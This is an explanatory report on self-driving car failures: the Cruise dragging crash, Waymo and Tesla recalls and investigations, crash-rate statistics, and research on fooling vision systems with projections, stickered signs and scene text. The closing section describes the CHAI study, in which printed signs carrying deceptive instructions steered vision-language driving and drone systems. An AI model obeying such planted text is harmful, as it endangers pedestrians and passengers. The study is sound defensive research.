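Cruise's car had nobody in it. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the crash and published a redacted version of the analysis with a law firm's investigation (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines scattered through these documents and draws harsher conclusions.

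Perception worked well at first. The car detected the woman 38 seconds before hitting her, classified her correctly and tracked her as she walked around the intersection. When the light turned green, the car pulled away alongside a Nissan in the lane to its left, and the woman started across the far crosswalk against the signal. The car predicted that she would be out of its lane in time. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in that lane.

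She did get clear of it, but then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. By 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its software's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software compared each predicted path with the car's own plan but did not check whether the two might hit each other. The Nissan hit her without braking first, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

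The impact threw her onto the Nissan's hood and roof. The Cruise car's tracking of her became intermittent, and she landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car began to brake and steer only 0.25 seconds before contact, because it detected occupied space in the road ahead. Occupancy detection let it react to something it could not reliably classify, but it had slowed by only 0.5 mph, to 18.6 mph, when it hit her.

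#### How a frontal collision became a side impact

After a collision, a separate part of Cruise's software estimated how severe it was and chose what the car should do next. One input was whether the impact was on the front, rear, left or right of the car, which the software determined from the object's tracked position just before impact.

But the lidar had a poor view of the area immediately in front of the car. Exponent found that it could detect only one of the woman's legs, which was raised and bent out towards the next lane. Without consistent detections, the software placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it. It therefore classified the frontal collision as a side impact, which it rated as less severe. The car then pulled over into the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision of this kind would have triggered.

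The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software searched for a better place to stop. The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off again with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because its wheels were turning at different rates, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote assistance staff, who could see and hear the scene, connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their approval before moving at all.

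According to Exponent, the intermittent "pedestrian" label did not contribute to the dragging. Cruise's collision software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, whether or not it had been classified. This was a sensible precaution because the response didn't depend on a label that might be wrong. The designers included no similar protection against getting the location of the impact wrong.

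#### Whether the car could have stopped

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had only just landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point. The redacted passages may contain an assumption that explains the discrepancy, but Koopman's argument is stronger on the public evidence. Exponent has better support for its claim that a human driver, who needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, would probably have hit her too.

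Koopman also objects to the earlier acceleration. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and a lower speed would have left more time to react to surprises. The car correctly predicted that she would clear the lane, so this criticism is about how much a car should rely on a prediction when a person is still in front of it, not about a perception error.

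Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023 (recall 23E-086 with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as a tendency to pull over after certain collisions when the car should stay put, such as after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary on October 2 with the updated software. The report covers the car's response to a collision and does not mention any change to how the car tracks a person after another vehicle hits them.

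### One category, one response

In both crashes, the system acted on a category despite having evidence against it. Uber's system in Tempe used the object's class to predict its path, and Cruise's in San Francisco used the side of the car that had been hit to determine whether to stay still. Uber's system had a series of positions that made little sense for a bicycle riding along a lane, and a label that kept changing. Cruise's had a recent track of a pedestrian just ahead, camera footage of the collision, and a view of her legs. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes the San Francisco crash as a kind of forgetting, in which the car lost a pedestrian it had been tracking and then moved off as though it had not just run over someone.

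Both cars' software could have responded more safely without determining exactly what had happened. Uber's could have slowed down for an object that it could not classify consistently. Cruise's could have kept the car where it was if there was any real chance that a person lay underneath, since waiting would only have blocked a lane. The same reasoning, which weighs how bad each outcome would be by how likely it is, favours braking for an object that is probably a plastic bag.

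It is less clear whether passing probabilities along would have saved either woman from harm. The public timelines list categories without their probabilities. If Uber's classifier assigned 99% to "vehicle" and then 99% to "bicycle", those figures would have given the planner high confidence in the wrong category both times. Keeping the history, as a Bayesian tracker does, would have helped in either case. In San Francisco, even the history was poor by the end, and it would have been more useful to carry forward the cruder fact that a person had been there a moment earlier and the car had not detected her leaving.

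### Mechanism and frequency

A good reconstruction can establish how a crash happened better than most other evidence can. It shows the order of events, which rule the software applied at each step, and what information it had at the time. The Tempe logs show that the sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Without the logs, one might reasonably have guessed that the sensors missed her in the dark.

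The quality of that evidence depends on who held the logs. In the Tempe case, the NTSB checked Uber's record of the car's motion against data from Volvo's modules and found that they matched. But Volvo's emergency braking was off, so investigators had no second set of classifications to compare with Uber's. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise and said it could not guarantee their accuracy or completeness. Koopman advises readers to assume that both published reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

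Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. On some of those trips the software almost certainly reclassified an object and dropped its history without causing harm, but even a perfect log of the fatal trip can't show whether this happened once a week or many times a minute. Without that frequency, nobody can work out how dangerous it was on average to drop the history, or how that risk compared with the risks of needless braking.

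Cruise had to search its historical driving data and run extensive simulations to estimate how often the failure might recur. Its estimate was one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles.

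## Recalls, investigations and crash rates of deployed fleets

A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect in vehicles already on the road must send NHTSA a report on the defect and its remedy. A robotaxi company rarely has to bring cars into a workshop for such a recall, because it owns the fleet and can install new software before it files the report. The reports often show which step in the driving system went wrong, but they are short and give only the manufacturer's account. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its reports on a utility pole, school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction, so readers have to infer the cause from the description of what the cars did.

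### A pole with a low damage score

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix drove into a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, a collision of this kind required four conditions at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
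- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score in the filing, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, the system detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it, and occupancy prediction alone would not correct that mistake.

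The defect appeared only when all four conditions held, which helps explain how it could go unnoticed in software dating back to March 2022. If each condition held independently in one pullover in ten, all four would coincide once in 10,000 pullovers. But the conditions probably aren't independent. An alley with a pole inside its boundaries seems more likely than an ordinary street to lack a properly mapped edge, so all four could coincide much more often in alleys than this calculation suggests.

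Waymo changed both the software and the map. The map change helps only where mapmakers drew the edge correctly, but the software change should also help at poles they missed.

A later Waymo recall concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded to the detection, without separating the two. Chains are difficult for either step because they fill very little of the space they block.

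### School buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around its front and down its left side, passing near children who were getting off. In October, NHTSA opened an investigation into the fleet's behaviour (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

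Waymo traced a series of such events to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car would stop or begin stopping for a school bus, then determine that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. A bus with its stop arm out is staying where it is, so a stationary car can hardly be holding it up. The car had enough information to yield, but its software gave more weight to a mistaken inference that the bus needed room to move.

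The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, which began with a release dated August 20, 2025. That release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Only the predictions sent to the feature had changed, not its code, so an engineer who tested the feature alone would have found nothing new.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, and filed the recall in December. With the new software, the vehicles no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025) that the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers in this respect.

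The Austin school district had asked Waymo to suspend service during the hours when children board and leave buses. Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025), and by December 1 the company had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin. In its filing, Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the defect, all from before the update was complete, so some of the others may have had a different cause.

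#### A wrong answer from remote assistance

One event after the update involved a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

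The car's caution was justified, but one wrong answer from an agent ended it. As an invented example, suppose the car had assigned a probability of 0.9 to the signals being active, and that agents answer correctly 95% of the time whether or not signals are active. By Bayes' rule, a "No" multiplies the odds of active signals by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, taking them from 9 to 1 to 9 to 19. The probability is still 0.32, which is too high for driving past children. The NTSB does not report what probability the car assigned, if any. The lights and stop arms also remained active after the agent replied, so the car could have kept checking them.

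Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo's claim to be better than people is at least conceivable. But in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Koopman doesn't show the calculation, and Peña gave KSAT no figures. Settling the matter would require counting how many stopped buses Waymo's vehicles and human drivers each met, as well as how many they passed. The number of recorded violations also depends heavily on how buses are monitored. Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while Koopman notes that the reports from Atlanta relied on observers.

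#### The second investigation

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. The Machine Record, a register of commercial robot incidents, lists it as RQ26006 in *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

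Both statements can be true if the later incidents fell between November 2025 and March 2026. Months without a citation are some evidence of improvement, but schools close for the summer, and violations can go unrecorded. The query may show that the update fixed the fault described in the recall but left other ways for a car to take the same wrong action.

#### A child between stopped cars

Later in January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who had stepped out of a vehicle in a queue and hurried across the road between it and the next one. The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, and the girl reported minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

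NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* lists an elementary school at drop-off time, other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The regulator is asking whether the car was cautious enough in that setting. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 4.1 metres to stop from 17 mph but only 1.4 metres from 10 mph, excluding reaction time. A classifier could not have labelled the child while she was hidden, so only the surroundings could have given the car a reason to go slower.

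### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this defect in 3,791 vehicles, which, on higher-speed roads, would slow but not stop for a flooded lane that might be impassable.

Slowing down is a sensible compromise for many uncertain hazards because it gives the system time for another look and makes any collision less severe. But a car that enters deep water can lose control even at low speed. The system had judged the road roughly correctly, but slowing down suited neither possibility very well, since the car could drive through shallow water and had to stay out of deep water.

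On the day of the event, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions make the cars less likely to encounter flooding but don't improve their response to it, and they depend on predicting where the water will be. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

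NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledged Waymo's recall on May 11, while the company was still developing the permanent remedy. The regulator required an amended report describing the remedy once it was developed.

### Closed freeways

On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing ramp closures and into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane and into the construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

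A system could label every cone in a row correctly and still treat the gaps between them as a way through, because only the cones' arrangement shows that the lane is closed. It is unclear from the filing whether this happened in the Bay Area, because its "and/or" leaves open how many of the cars recognised the closure and drove in anyway.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, began updating the software on June 16 and resumed freeway service on June 25. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also expanded remote assistance's ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

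On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. It then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets too.

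Neither the DMV's statement nor Waymo's explains whether the cars on Route 101 repeated the earlier failure or failed in a new way. Still, three cars entering one closure after a fix for that behaviour is strong evidence that the fix was incomplete. It is weaker evidence about how common the failure was, because cars with the same software and map are likely to make the same mistake in the same place.

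### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a camera-only Level 2 system that may not detect when its cameras are impaired. FSD includes a degradation detection system, which is supposed to warn the driver when glare, dust or something similar has impaired the cameras.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert about the cameras until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

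A camera can output "no vehicle ahead" because the road is empty or because the sun has washed out the image. The planner must be able to distinguish these cases, and at Level 2 so must the driver. NHTSA is concerned that the drivers may not have known that their cars had reached the limit of what FSD could handle.

Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been in the cars at the time, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. It apparently would have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

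NHTSA upgraded the case that month to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the stage that usually comes before any recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency plans to examine six more incidents that may be related, according to EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla*, a French-language report that credits Reuters.

In a July follow-up, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after the obstruction comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching off. It also asked for detection and classification distances in fog, smoke and glare, and for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title isn't evidence of what the document concludes, though it may suggest that Tesla's engineers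 thought the cameras needed help.

A more recent crash may not belong with the nine. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* points out that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and that nobody had established that poor visibility played a part.

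### Sorting the failures with ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise from how a vehicle is designed, without any component failing. It calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which can be a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. A triggering condition is the circumstance that exposes the weakness and leads to dangerous behaviour. The filings don't use these terms, so the table is an interpretation of what the filings describe.

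| Case | Functional insufficiency | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| Utility pole | Low damage score; missing edge on the map | A lone pole inside the road boundary and in the car's path |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Wrong inference about blocking a priority vehicle; clearing the way ranked above waiting | A stopped school bus with active signals |
| School bus, January 2026 | One remote answer enough to release the car | A wrong "No" from the agent |
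| Flooded road | Slowing treated as an adequate response | Deep water on a higher-speed road |
| Freeway construction | Closure not recognised, or ranked below other hazards | Ramp closure signs, or cones marking a closed lane |
| Tesla's cameras (alleged) | Loss of visibility not recognised, or warning too late | Glare, dust or other obscured views |

In the first four cases, the system registered the relevant object or hazard. It gave the pole a damage score, yielded to the first buses, sent a query about the bus in January and detected the water. A better classifier might have helped with the pole, if the pole's label affected the damage score, but it would have helped little with the flooded road.

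Four of the six perception-related failures occurred after detection, but the cases are too few to generalize from, and regulators hear about failures that somebody noticed. A company can search its logs for every bus that its cars stopped for and then passed, but an object that the software never registered leaves much less to search for. Detection failures may therefore be more common than the recalls suggest.

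ISO 21448 also separates hazardous scenarios that developers know about from those they do not. A recall moves one triggering condition from the unknown group to the known group, where engineers can work on it, but it does not show how many others remain unknown. Companies usually respond to that concern by citing the size and quality of their driving record.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

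Crash counts mean little without the distance driven. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to November 19. Waymo also runs by far the largest driverless service in the state. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found from federal data that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

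In December 2025, Waymo claimed 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Potter reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

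Waymo compares the crashes per mile of its driverless cars with a human crash rate estimated from police reports and traffic volumes in the same areas. Its researchers published a peer-reviewed version in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They counted crashes regardless of fault and adjusted the human figures for injury crashes that are not reported to the police. That adjustment matters because people often don't report minor crashes, whereas a robotaxi company has to.

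The choice of human benchmark is disputable. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober person in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. It also includes people who drove on a road that may flood, while Waymo can keep its cars off that road. Accounting for these differences could reduce Waymo's advantage considerably without removing it. For example, if the right human injury rate were half of Waymo's estimate, an 82% reduction would become a 64% reduction.

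Chance affects severe crash rates more because there are fewer severe crashes. Suppose human drivers would be expected to have 100 severe crashes over some distance and the fleet has five. The reduction is 95%, but the 95% interval for a count of five is about 1.6 to 11.7, so the true reduction could be from 88% to 98%. If the expected number were 20 and the fleet had one, the reduction would still be 95%, but the interval would widen to between about 72% and nearly 100%.

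Waymo has an interest in these results, but outsiders can check much of the underlying data, and NPR notes that analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets it has served. There is no equally firm basis for estimating Tesla's crash rate in poor visibility. NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented consistent identification of crashes and may have led to under-reporting.

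Waymo's crash record also leaves out most of the behaviour in its recalls. The company reported no collisions from the school bus defect, so those events did not count towards its crash rate, even when a car passed close to children. Koopman also argues that if the school bus failures were new in autumn 2025, the safe miles before then were driven by different software and did not predict how the new release would behave.

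### How little a clean record proves about rare events

Suppose an event has probability p on each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving n miles without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is where the 3,000 cases in the plastic bag example came from.

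Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was then adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's opening document in the school bus investigation. If a type of event had never occurred in those 100 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100 million miles, or about three a year at two million miles a week.

Roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles Americans drive, so a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher.

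For an unusual input, the relevant n is the number of times the fleet has encountered it. The next table assumes 100 million miles and no failures. It uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because 3/n is a poor approximation when n is very small.

| The fleet meets the input once every | Encounters | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 miles | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 1 million miles | 100 | 3% |
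| 10 million miles | 10 | 26% |
| 50 million miles | 2 | 78% |

In the last row, the car might fail on most encounters and still have no recorded failures. At a 78% failure rate, it would fail about once every 64 million miles. Even if every failure hurt someone, this would raise the injury rate of a fleet with one injury crash per million miles by less than 2%, too little to notice in the average.

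However, the average crash rate does limit how much total harm rare inputs could have caused. If there are a thousand different kinds, each appearing once every 50 million miles, the fleet encounters one of them every 50,000 miles, or about 40 times a week. Frequent injuries from those encounters would noticeably raise the crash rate. Waymo's record is therefore decent evidence that unusual inputs as a group have not caused many injuries on its past routes. It provides very little evidence about any particular input, and not much about the total harm after the fleet moves to new roads or installs new software.

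Millions of miles can include few relevant encounters, as the school bus release shows. Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September 2025 and later dated the first known event to September 22, perhaps two million miles after deployment. If cars met a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles, as in the first row, that distance would include about 100 encounters. Even if none of those encounters had involved a failure, the true failure rate could have been up to 3%.

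Repeated encounters are also not always independent. All thirteen entries in the freeway construction recall occurred on three dates, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. A hundred cars that safely pass the same closure don't provide a hundred independent tests, so applying the rule of three to all hundred gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is too low. Counting the number of different closures is safer.

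Developers can simulate 3,000 varied encounters with stopped school buses within days instead of waiting for them to occur in traffic. If the car handles all of them, developers can bound its failure rate at 0.1% under the simulated conditions. The bound applies on real roads only if the simulated buses, lights and surroundings vary as real ones do.

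## Experiments that change the scene and watch the output

Two trips down the same street differ in light, traffic and many other ways, so a fleet's logs rarely show which detail caused a software error. An experimenter can keep an object unchanged and alter only its surroundings, or leave the scene alone and add one object. If the output then changes, the alteration caused it. Crash records seldom establish a cause so directly. However, experimenters have to make sure that the model is responding to the new scene and not to traces of their editing.

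### Animals, elephants and swapped backgrounds

The early experiments did not involve cars. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those sites and at nine new ones in the same region. It misidentified the animal in 19% of pictures from familiar sites and 41% from new ones, although the mix of species was similar. When the pictures were cropped to the animals, the error rates were 8% and 20%, still more than twice as high at the new sites. The background may not be the only reason, because the new sites also differed in lighting and camera angle.

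A car gets many frames of each object, but this helps less than one might hope. When Beery and colleagues used the most confident answer from each short sequence of uncropped frames, the error rate at new sites fell only to 35%.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and called it a chair in one. At some positions, it also stopped detecting a cup elsewhere in the room. Across 29 images, a pasted object changed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions, by a fairly loose standard. The figure was only 4.5% when the pasted object covered none of the original objects, so much of the effect came from overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that pasted objects have hard edges not found in ordinary photographs, which may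 explain part of the effect.

To control for the cut edges that pasting leaves, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class, then onto one from a random class. Both sets of pictures had cut edges, so only the content of the background differed. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with the random backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found one that made a network name the background's class instead.

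More recent models have the same weakness. Bersch, Tran and Roig (*How Far Is Too Far?*, 2026) tested 35 models and found that accuracy fell steadily as the background became less related to the object. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower with the least related backgrounds than with the most related. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size, position and edges. One network they examined closely gave some wrong answers even though many parts of the image still pointed to the right one.

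Bersch and colleagues also found that the trend reversed for some backgrounds, more often in human surroundings than in nature. Streets are human surroundings, so it is hard to estimate the size of the effect on a road from pictures of birds and reefs.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail in more challenging conditions. Such rules arise because training rewards any cue that correlates with the label, even one unrelated to the object. Suppose 95 of every 100 cyclists in a training set are in a bicycle lane, and nothing else usually is. A network could learn to look for the lane and find 95% of cyclists on similar streets. On a benchmark made from those streets, it would score almost as well as a network that had learned what a bicycle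 looks like, but it would find almost no cyclists in a city without bicycle lanes.

The setting is also legitimate evidence, because it supplies the prior odds in Bayes' rule. Even a perfect reasoner would lose some accuracy if an experimenter shuffled all the backgrounds, mostly on blurred or distant objects. A sharp picture of a cow should have a likelihood ratio large enough to outweigh almost any prior, so a beach behind the cow should hardly matter. Yet Beery and colleagues show a photograph of cows on a beach for which a commercial service's five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

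### Pictures and projections taken for real objects

A network that recognizes pedestrians may still mistake a picture of one for a real person. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues (2020) projected a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X, which braked from 18 to 14 mph. They also played an advertisement on a screen in the road, with a stop sign that appeared in one corner for a fraction of a second, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car. An earlier 2020 version of the paper reports that phantom images could also make a driver-assistance system steer into the lane of oncoming traffic.

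The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, but a projection has no depth for them to measure. The researchers think that such systems rely on the camera anyway because missing a real pedestrian could be fatal. If so, relying on the camera was reasonable, and the problem was that the car lacked good evidence that the pedestrian was fake. These demonstrations used only a few vehicles, and Tesla has since replaced much of the software, so they don't establish a failure rate for its current cars.

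The picture can also be printed rather than shown on a screen. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes advertisements for billboards or buses in which a camera system detects a road sign that people overlook. Similar mistakes happen without an attacker. In *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), a vision-language model mistook an advertising board at a bus stop for a street sign.

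A stop sign that a road crew is carrying on the back of a truck is an even harder case. It is a real, solid sign of the right size, and only its place on a moving vehicle shows that it does not apply.

### Altered signs in the laboratory and on commercial cars

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their target classifier misclassified the sign as the type they had chosen in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But they had built the classifier themselves and designed the stickers with full access to it. The images were also already cropped to the sign, and the classifier's output did not control the car.

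*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply published the same year, found that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors, which have to find a sign in the whole scene before naming it. Later attacks did fool detectors, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed consistent success against one commercial car system.

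In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, including one based on Eykholt and colleagues' work. They designed each attack on two research models, without access to the cars' software. With the sign types that each car supports, this made 30 combinations, and they ran each three times.

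| Car | Stores a sign after it disappears | Combinations that hid a stop sign | Combinations that hid a speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | 0 of 6 | Not supported |
| C2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Yes | Not supported | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Yes | Not supported | 0 of 6 |

Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models the attackers had not designed for. One method fell from 89.8% to zero. However, three runs are very few. Even if they were independent, three failures would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%.

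Wang and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from how the cars store detected signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Such a car needs to detect a sign only once, so an attacker trying to hide the sign has to prevent every detection.

Suppose a car has m separate opportunities to store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability x, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, which has probability xᵐ. To make the car store a fake sign, it needs to succeed only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With x at 0.5 and five opportunities, the chance is 3% for hiding a sign and 97% for faking one. Averaging over frames, as the earlier papers did, would give 50% for both.

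The calculation helps to explain why an attack that succeeds in a high share of frames can have little effect on the road. Stickers made with Eykholt and colleagues' method hid a stop sign from a research model in 57% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames taken from 5 to 10 metres away. Wang and colleagues estimate that a car with this kind of storage would miss the sign entirely only 6.6% of the time.

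Storage cannot be the whole explanation, because C1 resisted every attack without it and C2, the only car that failed, has it. The low test speed also helped the cars. At the rooftop car park's 5 mph limit, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than four at 30 mph, so it has many more chances to detect the sign at least once.

The same design makes a car more vulnerable to fake signs. Wang and colleagues estimate that one published method, when tested on research models it was not designed for, succeeds 12.4% of the time at hiding a stop sign and 64.2% of the time at faking one. They did not try fake signs on the commercial cars.

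### Misleading text in the scene

Words in a scene can affect a vision-language model's output more than the rest of the image does. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an early finding that a handwritten label on an object made CLIP, a widely used model, classify the object as whatever the label named. It also cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models, in which accuracy fell by an average of 26% when the scene contained misleading text.

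Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether such text could also change what a machine does. They placed signs with deceptive instructions in view of driving and drone systems built on these models, both in simulation and with a small robotic car. In one simulated scene described in TechRadar's *Not even road markers are safe from hackers*, the car behaved correctly until the researchers added a sign, then tried to turn despite the pedestrians ahead. Press accounts put the success rate at 81.8% in the driving tests (Landes, *Researchers Show Self-Driving Cars Can Be Tricked by a Simple Printed Sign*) and up to 95% overall, with large differences between models (Heise, *Manipulated Road Signs*).

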